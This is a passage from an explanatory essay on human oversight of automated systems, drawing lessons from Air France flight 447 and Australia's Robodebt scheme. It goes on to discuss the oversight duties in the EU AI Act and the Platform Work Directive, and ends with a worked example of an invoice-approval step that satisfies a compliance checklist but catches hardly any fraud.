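| Looking for the cause | The procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude | A rapid series of other messages, one giving a maximum speed but no minimum |
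| Hearing the stall warning | Recognising an unexpected stall, because their exercises took place at low altitude and they knew what was coming | Guidance bars that vanished, reappeared and at times directed the pilot to raise the nose |
| Falling | Recovering from a full stall at high altitude | A warning that stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and restarted when the pilot lowered the nose |

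The last display was especially harmful because the warning came back when the copilot did the right thing, and at least twice he reacted by raising the nose again.

The BEA lists both kinds of problem as causes without ranking them, but earlier incidents help to separate their effects. Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings while cruising. None of those the BEA studied carried out the emergency manoeuvre for this fault, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Yet these crews stayed close to their flight path and came to no harm. So confusion was common, and the pilots' handling of the aircraft in the first minute, when lack of practice mattered most, probably made it fatal on flight 447. The displays mattered more afterwards, because they gave the pilots little chance to notice their mistake.

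The two problems also made each other worse. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots must switch off the guidance bars, so a crew that had practised it well might have removed one of the misleading displays. The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise handling stalls manually, and asked regulators to consider a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air.

The crash is weaker evidence of deskilling than it may seem. The copilots lacked the skill of flying by hand at high altitude mainly because they had never trained for it in flight, not because years of automation had eroded it. Most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' later simulator test also responded badly when their airspeed readings failed, so the problem wasn't limited to this crew.

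Airbus, Air France and the regulators already knew that ice could block the probes. They considered the risk under control partly because a written procedure required crews to step in. They failed to notice that crews repeatedly didn't use the procedure, so the system was less safe than they thought.

### How Robodebt took people out of debt decisions

The pilots of flight 447 had full authority over the aircraft but didn't understand what it was doing, whereas many people involved in Robodebt knew what was wrong and couldn't stop it.

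The scheme looked for welfare overpayments going back to 2010. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's income evenly over the year. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost their job and claimed benefits until June. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while they were on benefits, so the computer calculates an overpayment that never happened.

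Compliance officers had previously looked into such discrepancies and contacted the people concerned. In the scheme's online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people, according to the official report as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). ACS's *Crude and cruel* reports that the scheme aimed to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Spending even half an hour on each notice would have required about 250 full-time staff. Recipients had to find the errors themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

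### Who objected, and why it didn't help

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Many of them address why objections had failed.

| Who raised the problem | Why the scheme continued | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff | Managers had no good process for hearing and answering them | Open feedback, and consultation before new programmes start |
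| Government lawyers and an outside law firm | Officials went ahead despite early legal doubts and later left critical advice in draft | Finalise draft advice within three months or record why not |
| Members of the appeals tribunal | Each ruling settled one person's case, and the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions | Publish important decisions and bring them to the attention of senior officials |
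| The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | The investigation depended on what the departments disclosed | A legal duty on departments to assist |

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. It stopped only when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. The averaging rule was simple enough for a clerk to see the flaw without a better explanation, but being able to inspect it was of little use to the people who objected over those three years, because they lacked the authority to change it.

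According to the Commission's report, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. This convincingly explains the scale of the harm, but automation alone didn't make the debts unlawful. An officer ordered to apply the same rule by hand would have produced the same wrong debts more slowly. Putting a person back into the process would have helped only if that person could refuse to use averaging, or at least ask for payslips.

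The Commission also wants the government to publish the rules its automated systems follow, so that independent experts can examine them. It asks the government to consider giving a body the power to audit those systems. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney, who had ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member, argues that such reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes.

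### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general law on overseeing AI. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, policing and essential services. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people whom an organisation puts in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

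1. **Understand and monitor the system.** They need to know what it can and can't do, and be able to detect when something goes wrong. The pilots of flight 447 couldn't do this once their displays became confusing.
2. **Remain aware of automation bias.** Awareness may achieve little by itself. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed it into errors.
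3. **Interpret its output correctly.** This includes using whatever tools the provider supplies for the purpose.
4. **Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.** Robodebt's frontline staff lacked this power.
5. **Interrupt it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt "in a safe state". This condition is important, because some automation isn't safe to switch off. When flight 447's autopilot disconnected, the danger began.

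For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

### What employers must do, and when

Only the employer can give staff the time and permission to use the stop button that a provider builds into a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may pose a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate most incidents, but it could be too short to reveal a decline in checking over several years.

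Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. The duty doesn't give them a right to refuse. It also may not cover everyone whose job changes. A recruiter who now approves an AI's shortlist supervises the system, and it's unclear whether the recruiter is also "subject to" it.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them a few days before they were due to start in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

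The same amendment weakened a duty that covers all AI systems, including low-risk ones. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty would burden small companies too heavily. That may be true, but an employer can now comply by offering a course, even if nobody learns much from it.

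### Rights for platform workers and works councils

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives rights to people whom automated systems manage. It covers those who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported. They can also request a review of important decisions, and the platform must respond within two weeks. Reviewers need the authority to override the system, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Without that protection, even a well-trained reviewer may approve everything for fear of losing their job. But workers can challenge only the decisions they know about, and a courier may never ask for a review if the app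 offers them fewer deliveries without telling them.

Workers can also influence a system before their employer introduces it. In France, larger companies have to consult an elected staff committee, similar to a works council in other countries, about new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting its committee. The company had called the project a pilot, but the court found that the company had begun to introduce the tools, since staff were already using them.

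This ruling matters for staged automation because a company can call each early step a trial and consult staff only once reversing course would be expensive. The committee gives an opinion but has no veto. The case shows that workers can delay an AI system to get consulted, but not that consultation improves oversight.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argues that legal duties of oversight can do harm. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Policies that wrongly assume people can do this make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Officials and the public feel safe because a person is in charge, and when something goes wrong, the agency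 and the vendor can blame that person.

The first step fits the experiments in which people approved most of the dangerous actions they reviewed. Working conditions make the problem worse, because human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green told the Financial Times (quoted in Hindi, 2025). But the claim is too strong if it covers every kind of oversight. The lung radiologists studied by Lebovitz and colleagues made good use of an AI's suggestions because they had detailed scans and time to examine them.

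The second step is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human oversight. Flight 447 is a partial parallel, since the industry tolerated a known fault partly because it counted on pilots to follow a procedure they seldom used. However, Robodebt shows that a government can also adopt a terrible system without promising any serious human review.

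Defenders of these laws can reply that inspectors can check many of the duties. An inspector can read training records, ask a reviewer to stop the system on the spot, and divide the day's cases by the hours available. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, proposes that organisations should be able to show what information the reviewer had at the time and whether they could have intervened, as well as that somebody approved the decision. Such records would show whether a reviewer had access to the evidence, but not whether they looked at it.

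The reply is right about authority and workload, but less convincing about competence. The pilots of flight 447 held every licence they needed, and their training met the legal requirements. A planted error tests whether somebody can catch a mistake, which a course certificate doesn't show. Articles 14 and 26 don't set a minimum catch rate and, unlike the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, don't specify how often staff must prove their skill.

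Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and to show, with evidence from tests, that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system. This process would probably be too slow to require for every office tool, but the demand for evidence is reasonable wherever a mistake could ruin somebody's life. It also largely answers the objection that oversight duties are empty, because an agency couldn't assume that its reviewers would catch errors.

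### An approval step that satisfies the checklist

Paying suppliers isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the invoice company. If the company followed the article voluntarily at step 3, where a clerk approves each payment, it could have something to show for each of the five requirements and still catch hardly any fraud.

| Requirement | What the company shows an inspector | What happens at the clerk's desk |
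|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A certificate from the vendor's two-hour course | The course didn't mention that the system ignores changes of bank account |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A yearly reminder by email | The clerk agrees with the reminder and approves the next 200 payments |
| Interpret the output | A guide to the system's confidence scores | A fraudulent invoice that copies a familiar template scores 97 per cent |
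| Override | A "reject" button and a written right to use it | Each rejection requires a ten-minute form, and the manager counts payments cleared per day |
| Interrupt | A button that halts all payments | The clerk has never pressed it, because suppliers would complain |

Rejecting five payments would use up half of the clerk's 100 minutes a day, so the clerk has a strong reason to approve any payment that looks normal.

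Whether this arrangement complies depends on how regulators interpret the requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively". The company passes if they check only that each item in the middle column exists, but it should fail if they plant 50 fraudulent invoices and the clerk approves 43. The company could then remove the form, stop counting cleared payments and have the system hold every changed bank account until the clerk has phoned the supplier. Planting another 50 fraudulent invoices would show whether these changes had worked.
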